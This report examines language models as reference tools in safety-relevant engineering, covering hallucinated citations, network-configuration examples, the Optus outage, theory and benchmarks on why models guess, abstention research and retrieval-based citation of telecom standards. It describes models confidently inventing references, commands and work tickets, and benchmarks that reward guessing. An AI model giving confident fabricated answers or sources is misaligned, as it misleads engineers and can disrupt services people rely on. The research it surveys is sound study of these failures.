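# Language models as reference tools in safety-relevant engineering: hallucinated citations and verifiable sources

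## What it means to use a language model as an engineering reference

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, over and over, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers consult them much as they would a handbook or an experienced colleague, for router commands and the wording of standards as well as for the likely cause of an alarm. The answers tend to arrive in the same assured prose whether or not anything supports them. Researchers call an answer a hallucination when it is plausible but false, or has no basis in any source the model had. (Some computer scientists dislike the word because it treats software as a mind, but no substitute has caught on.)

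Suppose a network engineer asks a language model which command makes a Cisco 8000 series router spread traffic over several equally good routes learned through external BGP. Separate networks use BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. "External" means that the route came from a different network. Cisco explains in a sample configuration that BGP picks one best path among equals by default. The `maximum-paths` command lets it use several.

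The *BGP Configuration Guide for Cisco 8000 Series Routers* (Cisco, 2025) gives the exact sequence of commands: `router bgp` with the network's number, `address-family ipv4 unicast`, `maximum-paths ebgp 64` (or some other number), and `commit`, which puts the change into effect. Even for this small question, the answer varies within the series, because the maximum number of paths depends on the hardware and the software release. Release 7.3.1 raised the limit to 128. Release 24.4.1 raised it to 256, but only on the hardware that Cisco lists, and two later releases each added a model to the list.

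### Answering from memory, from documents and from the device

A model with no other help answers from memory. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. To answer a question *q*, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer *w*₁ … *w*ₙ is therefore

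P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁).

No term in that product stands for whether the answer is true, or for where it came from.

The model's weights hold traces of Cisco's guide, mixed with traces of other manuals and forum posts on the same subject, rather than a copy that the model could open. How accurately a model reproduces something seems to depend a good deal on how often it was repeated in the training data. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites Niimi's finding that models reproduce the reference to a paper more accurately the more citations the paper has, in a log-linear relation. That is a worry for engineers, whose questions are often about one product in one release. In Cisco's older IOS software, for instance, the command was `maximum-paths 2`, without `ebgp`, as Safari Books Online's *Routing Over Multiple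 Paths with Equal Costs* shows. The forms with and without `ebgp` are both plausible continuations of a sentence about Cisco and BGP.

*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes a field trial of a chatbot that 105 engineers used in 2025 while building and running ShowNet, a demonstration network of about 700 devices at a Tokyo trade fair. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. When one engineer asked for basic configuration commands for a Cisco 8000, the chatbot gave commands for IOS XE, but the 8000 runs IOS XR, a different Cisco operating system with a different command structure.

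Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model so that it can answer from them and not only from what it learned in training. The ShowNet chatbot could search that year's design documents and operation guide, plus configuration files from 166 devices in the previous year's network. Such systems usually convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar topics. They convert the question too, find the passages with the nearest lists, and add those passages to the model's input. The model still predicts the next token, but the right command may now be in its input, and the engineer can check the answer against the same passage.

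In a ShowNet exchange very close to the question above, an engineer gave a chatbot with retrieval the configuration of a Cisco Nexus switch and asked why the switch was using only one of several external BGP routes. The chatbot correctly pointed to two missing settings, one of them `maximum-paths 64`. That command is right for a Nexus, but the guide for the 8000 puts `ebgp` before the number. Retrieval helps only if the store contains the document for the right product and the search finds it.

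An agent is a model that can call tools over several steps. ShowNet's chatbot had one tool that listed the accessible devices with their operating systems, and another that sent a command to a device. When the model called the second tool, a separate program logged in to the router, ran the command and added the result to the model's input. An agent with such tools could find that the engineer's router runs IOS XR, then run `show cef misc`, which according to Cisco's guide displays the platform's limits on parallel paths. It could then use that router's limits in its answer.

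A language model with tools still depends on what it learned in training. The ShowNet software gave the model no list of valid commands for each device, so the model had to compose them from its training. The chatbot also had access to real records, but when an engineer asked about the tickets (work orders) assigned to one organisation, it listed several, none of which existed. Nakamura and Eguchi could not identify the cause.

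### How a manual earns trust

Cisco's guide has an identified author, the company that makes the router, and a publication date, 14 November 2025. It also has a table for recording later changes. Its title gives its scope, and its tables narrow that scope for each feature by listing the software release and often the hardware. The guide also points readers to a public database of known defects. Other vendors do much the same. According to the applicability note in *BGP Multipath*, Nokia's chapter on the same feature, Nokia first wrote the text for release 14.0.R4 of its router software, the commands in the current edition follow release 21.10.R1, and some of the options need 19.5.R1 or later. A technical standard has a responsible committee and an edition, and a vendor's defect notice normally has a date and a list of affected versions.

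Manuals can still contain errors. In Cisco's guide, the sample output for a router with 128 paths has a header line that gives the number as 35. Cisco also disclaims any warranty and leaves users fully responsible for how they apply the text. But a reader who finds a mistake knows who made it and which edition contains it, and the publisher can correct it for everyone. An answer that a model generates from memory has no edition, so the same question may later produce different wording, and no correction will reach an engineer who copied the earlier answer.

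### When an error can hurt someone

In this report, engineering is safety-relevant when an error can injure people or interrupt a service they depend on. This definition is based on consequences, not industry, so it covers much of the routine work of running a telephone network as well as railway signalling and power grids.

On 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia, a contractor to Australia's second-largest carrier, Optus, were upgrading firewalls and took one out of service without diverting its traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) recounts that ordinary calls were rerouted but emergency calls were not. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of emergency calls failed (455 of 600, according to AAP) across two states, as well as the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Information Age (2026) reports that the outage has since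 been linked to two deaths. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duty to connect emergency calls, which ACMA's chair called "a fundamental legal obligation". On 11 September 2026, a later outage disrupted some emergency calls for 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026).

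The 2025 outage is useful here, although no account of it mentions a language model, because the engineers were doing three kinds of work for which people now use models, and all three went wrong.

Engineers at Optus and Nokia had to look up the procedure for the upgrade. Nokia chose one from 2022 that did not include diverting traffic, and three reviewers missed the omission. The engineers also had to diagnose a fault. Alerts went off at both companies, and Nokia's engineers attributed theirs to the upgrade itself. The work also involved changing a live system, when an engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution. The independent review that Optus commissioned blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly carried out a procedure that colleagues had selected and checked, and that the review never established why they selected it. The objection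 seems sound. If it is, more discipline in following documents would not have helped much, because the document was the wrong one.

Lookup, diagnosis and action need different evidence. A reader can check a looked-up answer against the document that contains it. A diagnosis is a claim about one network at one moment. A manual can show that a missing `maximum-paths` line leaves a router with a single route, but only the router's configuration can show that the line is missing. An action needs even more evidence, because a correctly formed command that matches the manual can still cut off somebody's calls. Nakamura and Eguchi's software could change device configurations, but they switched that ability off for fear of disrupting the network.

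The boundaries are easy to cross in practice. Someone who asks for the multipath command is doing a lookup, but once they type `commit`, they have used the model's answer to change a network's configuration.

### Five ways the sourcing of an answer fails

An answer can be true but badly sourced, or false with a respectable-looking reference. The five distinct sourcing failures below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to notice. The examples are invented, but they describe the contents of Cisco's guide accurately.

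A language model may answer without giving a source. In an invented example, the model's whole reply is "Use `maximum-paths ebgp 128`." This is correct on a suitable router, but the engineer has nothing to check it against and isn't told that the limit depends on the software release.

A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist. An invented example is "See the *Cisco 8000 Multipath Field Guide*, section 9.3", where neither the guide nor the section exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no valid record of the work and some of the bibliographic information is verifiably fabricated. A reference that only leaves out an author or a venue does not count.

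Sometimes a model cites a real source but gets the details wrong. In an invented example, an answer names Cisco's guide correctly but sends the reader to page 286 for the 128-path instructions, which begin on page 186. Page 286 covers what happens when a link fails. For academic references, *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking citations, distinguishes a wrong venue, a wrong year, and an identifier that is invalid or belongs to another work. A citation with such an identifier can look complete but fail to lead the reader to the source. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that, in earlier studies, models got titles right most often and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, least often. If engineering references behave alike (which those studies did not test), the clause and release numbers would be the parts to distrust. Researchers distinguish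 fabricated references from garbled ones in different ways, so the error rates they report are hard to compare.

A harder case is the unsupported citation, in which the source is real but does not support the claim it is cited for. In an invented example, a model answers that "Every Cisco 8000 router supports 256 paths on any release" and cites page 190 of the guide. One sentence on that page, read alone, seems to support this, but the table below it limits the feature to particular releases and hardware. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list nine categories of incorrect citation, and this example would fall under over-generalisation. Other categories include altered numbers, reversed meanings, and sources that support only part of a claim. They found published examples of every category except the catch-all "other", so these errors are not unique to machines.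 Somebody has to read the cited passage to find them, because checking that the source exists is not enough.

A source that supports the claim is still not enough if it is outdated or covers another product or version. In an invented example, an answer tells the owner of a Cisco 8000 to type `maximum-paths 2` and cites a handbook for the older IOS software, which does contain that line. Liu and colleagues define an incorrect citation as one whose evidence passage does not support the claim. This citation could pass, since the passage and the command match word for word. To see that the handbook does not match the router, a checker must know which router the owner has. The Optus procedure from 2022 was a failure of this kind. It was a real document, and the engineers who reviewed it found nothing wrong.

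People who want to make these tools trustworthy disagree about where to begin. Some would train models to decline to answer or say they do not know, since ordinary training tends to reward guessing over abstaining. Others want every claim to come with a source that the engineer can open and check. A more practical group would test the advice on a copy of the network before anyone applies it to the real one. Safety engineers already have standards for deciding when to rely on a software tool's output, and they would hold language models to the same standards.

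## Why models answer without support, and the case for training them to abstain

People who want models to abstain argue that models guess because both their training and the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

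In November 2025, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None replied that it did not know or asked where the letters came from, as a colleague probably would. An engineer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar alarm code also risks getting a wrong answer instead of an admission that it does not know or a request for context.

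### Writing true text is at least as hard as recognising it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, which is the long stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance with human ratings of its answers, partly to reduce false statements. The theorem concerns a model that has been through pretraining but not post-training.

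Kalai and colleagues compare producing a plausible text that contains no falsehood with judging whether a finished text is valid, a task they call Is-It-Valid. They prove that a pretrained model that rarely fails at the first task would also be good at the second. The model must therefore produce errors where validity is hard to judge.

The proof turns the language model into a judge. Let *V* be the set of valid texts, *E* the set of plausible but false ones, and |*V*| and |*E*| the number of texts in each. The model gives every text a probability. The judge calls a text valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, and false otherwise. Half of the judge's exam consists of valid texts, in the proportions of the training data, and half consists of false texts picked at random from *E*. Let err_IIV be the share of the exam that the judge gets wrong, and err the share of the model's own output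 that is false. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in the training data.

The factor of two comes from the judge's two possible errors, which are passing a false text and failing a true one. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam, but the judge passes it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the exam. The judge fails a true text when the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model gives its low-rated texts about the right total probability. The true texts among them can hold at most 1/|*E*| each, and nearly all the rest of that total goes to false texts.

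If the judge misclassifies 10% of its test cases, false texts outnumber valid ones 100 to 1, and δ is zero, then the model's output is false at least 0.2 − 0.01 = 19% of the time.

Some of the assumptions make the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues assume that every training text is true, and they expect the mistakes in real data to lead to more errors. They also assume that the set of plausible texts is finite. The bound is informative only if false texts greatly outnumber valid ones, because otherwise the middle term cancels it out, as it does for yes-or-no questions. A separate theorem covers multiple choice.

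The assumption about δ matters most for what follows. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster's average forecast is a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated in this weak sense, even if the forecasts for particular days are poor. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a larger δ would predict better after a simple rescaling of some of its probabilities. Post-training can increase δ again.

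### Facts that appear only once

Correct answers are easy to tell from wrong ones when they follow a pattern, as spelling does, so a model trained on millions of correctly spelled sentences rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's.

For facts of this kind the theorem gives a number. Assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. Call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, and let sr be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability,

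err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*|ₘᵢₙ − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*|ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, each of which has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a hundred million training examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms lower that minimum only to about 18%. With a million examples, they lower it by about 12 points, so the result is informative only for very large collections of facts.

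Singletons predict errors, even though they appear in the data, because their frequency indicates how common missing facts are. Alan Turing devised the estimate behind this. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the argument. Training cannot depend on an answer that is missing from the data, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were chosen after training ends, which makes the model's output a blind guess.

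Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training data would not solve the problem, because the theorem already accounts for them. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the text it learned from, but when it does answer an unseen question, it has no correct answer to draw on. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

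Some engineering facts follow common patterns, while others are arbitrary. Thousands of manuals and forum posts repeat the layout of a BGP configuration block, so a model should seldom get it wrong. The release that raised the Cisco 8000's limit to 256 paths, Release 24.4.1, is a more arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday. Nothing about the number 256 implies that release, and few documents mention the two together. Clause numbers in standards are similar, since a committee could have put the same requirement in clause 7.4.3 or 7.4.5. The theorem therefore suggests errors in which the syntax is flawless but the limit, release or clause is wrong.

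The theorem does not fit these facts exactly, because they are not purely random. Release numbers rise over time and limits tend to be powers of two, so a guess will be right more often than a guessed birthday. However, the theorem weights questions by how often they appear in the training data. Engineers presumably look up obscure facts more often than those facts appear there, because they remember the common commands.

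### Why references are easy to fabricate

References are regular in form and mostly arbitrary in content. Surnames, year, title and DOI appear in the same order in millions of documents, so a model learns that order thoroughly, but it has to learn each paper's DOI as a separate fact. It can therefore produce a reference that looks perfect but doesn't lead to a source. In earlier studies, models got titles right most often and DOIs least often, which fits this account because a title has some connection with the paper's subject.

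The singleton theorem does not explain fabricated references very well, though, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Researchers want their work to be known, so a reference appears on home pages and CVs as well as in other papers, and few references should be singletons. Yet models have been notorious for fabricating them. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so it allows for a higher one, but something else must be causing many of the errors.

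Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks are a poor way to store titles and less reliable than a database. They illustrate how a model's design can make it bad at a task with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

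That would also explain why accuracy rises so gradually with a work's fame. If a model stored references as a database does, one clear sighting would be enough. Niimi's log-linear relation between citations and accuracy implies instead that each further gain takes a multiple of the citations before it. A vendor's release note or a clause in a niche standard would be near the bottom of that curve. (Measured rates of fabrication vary widely, and a later section compares them.)

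### Inside the model, between answering and abstaining

A model may give an unsupported answer even when its internal calculations contain a sign that the question has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for where that sign is lost. They studied ten open models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), with 3 to 14 billion weights. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections that include unanswerable questions. In one collection, the unanswerable questions are those to which nobody knows the answer. In another, they are those whose answer is not in the supplied passage. In the third, they require several facts, and the researchers had removed a document that the model needed.

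For the first token of each model's reply, Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence". A positive difference indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

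When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was lower for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model (Qwen 9B) to 41% in the worst (Gemma 4B).

A model passes its input through dozens of layers, and the researchers traced the margin to typically about 5% of the components in them. Components that push towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that push towards abstaining. By 60–70% of the way through the layers, the share of answering components that had appeared was more than twice the share of abstaining components. The later push towards abstaining was often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that had already built up.

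Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the models also declined 41.5% of the questions they should have answered, up from 32.0%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate unsupported answers. A small separate program that read the same components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained more usable information about their own limits than their behaviour showed.

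These findings are useful for engineering tools because the test with missing documents resembles a retrieval system failing to find the right manual. They are less relevant to the wrong router command, because Nguyen and colleagues did not examine wrong answers to questions that have right answers. Their models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. When they repeated part of the work on models with 27 and 35 billion weights, the separate program still helped by 6.3 points.

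### How exams reward guessing

Post-training should remove many of the errors that pretraining causes, but it removes only some. The strongest part of the case for abstention is its explanation of why it does not remove more. Developers choose between versions of a model largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

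OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. O4-mini ranks first on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, though it was wrong nearly three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, scores a broken fix the same as an admission that the model has none. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions seem to put "I don't know" at 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6. They argue that adding another hallucination test will not change much as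 long as the scores used to sell models reward guesses.

They propose to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%.

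Suppose a wrong command on a live router does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. The model should then answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for abstaining.

No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift, and that a limit set too high is worse than many other mistakes. In network work, a wrong `show` command usually wastes only a minute, because it just displays information. A wrong change to a firewall that carries emergency calls could justify a penalty of 999, which means answering only above 99.9% confidence. The strongest argument for stating the penalty is that one model could then guess freely about `show` commands and abstain on firewall changes unless it is nearly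 certain.

A repeat of the SimpleQA test gives some support to this. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it correctly answered some questions it would otherwise have declined. It got 21.8% of questions right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

### Four models and a stated penalty

In the main experiment, in February 2026, the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions have since replaced all four. Each model was tested with and without a simple safeguard, which had it answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and otherwise replied "I don't know".

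The table shows the results when no penalty was mentioned. Kalai and colleagues also report right answers minus wrong ones, so the shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
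| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third of those in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered each model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer judging by the usual leaderboard would leave it out.

Next, the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised the net score from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Adding the safeguard now raised every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the system picked the better of the two answers and did not abstain. The paper's main practical finding is that developers have a reason to adopt the safeguard once an exam penalizes errors and states the penalty.

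The same experiment's results at penalties of 3 and 9 fit the abstention view less well. The models generally abstained more as the stakes rose. But without the safeguard, all four were badly overconfident and scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 90% confident.

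SimpleQA consists of trivia, such as the years in which a Mexican politician held office. The researchers ran the models on default settings and warn against reading the results as a ranking. They did not test any engineering questions, where the effect probably runs in the same direction but may differ in size.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also apply the penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero, the best policy is again to answer only when confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank right answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last, but as Kalai and colleagues observe, this ranking does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

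Nguyen and colleagues cite several methods for training models to abstain. Some use reinforcement learning and others use fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. One of these methods, R-Tuning (2024), teaches models to reply "I don't know". The examples need to be chosen with care, because in work by Gekhman and others, cited by Kalai and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on new facts reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.

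### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions in fields including law, health, engineering and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

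That was the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 models had much lower rates around the start of that month, at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second. Artificial Analysis reports that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

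Gemini 4 Carbon led the table with a net score of 54. By the same arithmetic, it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 answered nine more questions per hundred correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon did, but it also answered seventeen more wrongly.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 has the higher plain accuracy, but Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about half of what a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one gained one, Carbon would score about +18 per hundred questions and Fable 5.1 about −130. About 93% of Carbon's answers were right, so on this test it exceeds the 90% threshold that all four models missed on a different test in February. Some of its individual answers may still have been much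 less than 90% likely to be right. But language models evidently don't have to be as overconfident as they were in early 2026.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version is harder because the company removed questions that most models had learned to answer.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however many that is. In an earlier edition of the table, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, with about a billion weights. Buyers need to see a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

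OpenAI publishes much lower figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2, first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

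The gap between 2% and 59% comes at least partly from the choice of questions. For GPT-5.2, an earlier model, OpenAI used prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access check the responses for factual errors. Most such conversations probably don't depend on obscure facts. Artificial Analysis deliberately asks hard questions and calculates its rate only over those the model fails to answer correctly. An engineer's question about one release of one router is probably closer to the Artificial Analysis questions than to OpenAI's prompts.

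### Confidence, usefulness and whether errors are inevitable

Abstention depends on the model's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy. One way to estimate confidence is to check whether two answers agree, but this fails when the model makes the same mistake twice. Confidence is also hard to verify at the levels dangerous work requires. To show with 95% certainty that a model's error rate on a type of task is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and few companies have that many questions with known answers about their own firewalls.

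Another weakness of stated penalties, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state them. A model has to infer the stakes from a question such as "how do I isolate this firewall?", which may not mention that emergency calls run through the firewall. An employer could set one penalty for the whole tool, but it would be too strict for harmless lookups or too lax for questions about making changes.

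A tool that abstains too much may also lose its users. The ten small models in Nguyen and colleagues' study declined almost a third of the answerable questions, and GPT-5-mini declined over half of SimpleQA. An engineer who gets "I don't know" from the company's approved assistant during an outage may well turn to another chatbot that always answers. Neither study tested whether people do this. If they do, a cautious model could leave a network no safer. Answering too readily also causes problems, as with agents that report faults in healthy networks.

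Others object that hallucination cannot be eliminated at all. Kalai himself published *Calibrated language models must hallucinate* with Vempala in 2024. The 2025 preprint also describes theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output.

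OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. This is logically correct, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free collection. The theorem does not apply to either program because both are poor models of language. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved model should therefore be miscalibrated in their sense, with abstentions more frequent in its output than in its training text. OpenAI adds that recognising one's limits can take less ability than being right. For example, a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

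The two sides disagree less than it seems. Under the critics' theorems, a model that avoids all invalid output must give up some of its range, and abstaining is one way to do so. How much range an engineer loses has to be measured, and Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that the loss has become tolerable. Per hundred questions, it gives nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and seventeen fewer wrong ones.

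The reply depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. A model trained on material that is out of date or about another product can be wrong without being uncertain. The older IOS form of `maximum-paths` was correct for years and probably appears in many handbooks and forum posts. A model could give it to the owner of a Cisco 8000 twice in a row, with high confidence, and pass the consistency check.

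## The case for a checkable source behind every claim

If the answer comes with its source, an engineer can catch that mistake without knowing how confident the model was. Anyone who opens the handbook will see that it covers Cisco's older IOS software and not the 8000. People who take this view want the model to find the right clause and the engineer to read it, so that the engineer trusts the document's publisher and not the model.

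*CellularS2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on mobile network security, applies the argument to telecom standards. A network depends on thousands of specifications, each hundreds or thousands of pages long, so a model's memory is not enough for trustworthy analysis. Each answer should rest on a passage the reader can look up.

A source that a model names from memory does not meet the demand for a checkable source, because the model predicts the title just as it predicts the rest of its answer. In *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering*, Caraus, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) asked two open models to name the sources of their answers to questions from a wireless textbook. DeepSeek-R1 never named the textbook, and Gemma 3 did so only occasionally. The researchers used these replies to judge whether the models had seen the book in training, and did not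 check whether the named sources supported the answers.

### From document to citation

A retrieval system starts by splitting documents into passages. In the system behind *CellularS2-Bench*, each passage is a subclause, a table or a figure, and keeps a label such as its clause number. For a sample question about when a phone making an emergency registration gets integrity protection (which detects tampered messages), the system finds clauses 5.5.1 and 5.4.2 of the specification TS 24.501. The labels come from the database, so the model does not have to reproduce them from its training.

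Besides comparing lists of numbers to find passages with a similar meaning, the search usually matches the words themselves, which finds exact strings such as the name of a field or the number of a specification. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, a common formula for combining the two is

score(*q*, *c*) = α × similarity of meaning + (1 − α) × overlap of words,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1.

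The software then gives the model the best passages with their labels and tells it to put a label after each claim. A separate program can reject any label that was not in the input. This check rules out fabricated references, but not citations to passages that don't support the claim.

The system also needs a way to refuse. It can stop when no passage scores above a threshold, or the model can reply that the passages do not contain the answer. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (2026) describes a system for auditing 5G security standards with a "cite-or-drop" rule, which omits any claim without a citation from the answer. The decision to refuse then depends on what the search found as well as on the model's confidence.

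### Why telecom standards are hard to search

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G mobile networks. According to *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026), one research collection holds more than 30,000 3GPP documents and about 535 million words. Reading it all at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about twelve years.

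The rules in these documents have many conditions, which are often stated elsewhere. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes references to a clause of the same document, to a clause of another document, to a whole document and to a figure. A clause in specification TS 38.211 may define a feature, while TS 38.214 sets the conditions for using it. The clause in TS 38.214 may share few words with the engineer's question, so a search for similar text can easily miss it.

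Dang, Tan and colleagues note in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) that 3GPP revises its specifications every quarter and takes two to three years for each new release. Two versions of a clause may differ by a single number. Ordinary retrieval treats them as similar passages and cannot tell the superseded version from its replacement, as *The Revision Is the Evidence* points out. Kumar and colleagues add that general-purpose models tend to mix up releases when they answer from memory.

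Much of the detail is in tables. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, collected 2,220 tables from 13 specifications and found that 38% had footnotes qualifying the values. They put 500 multiple-choice questions to 20 open models, all from 2025 or earlier. Without the table, no general-purpose model got more than 41% right. A small model the researchers had trained on 3GPP material got 58%.

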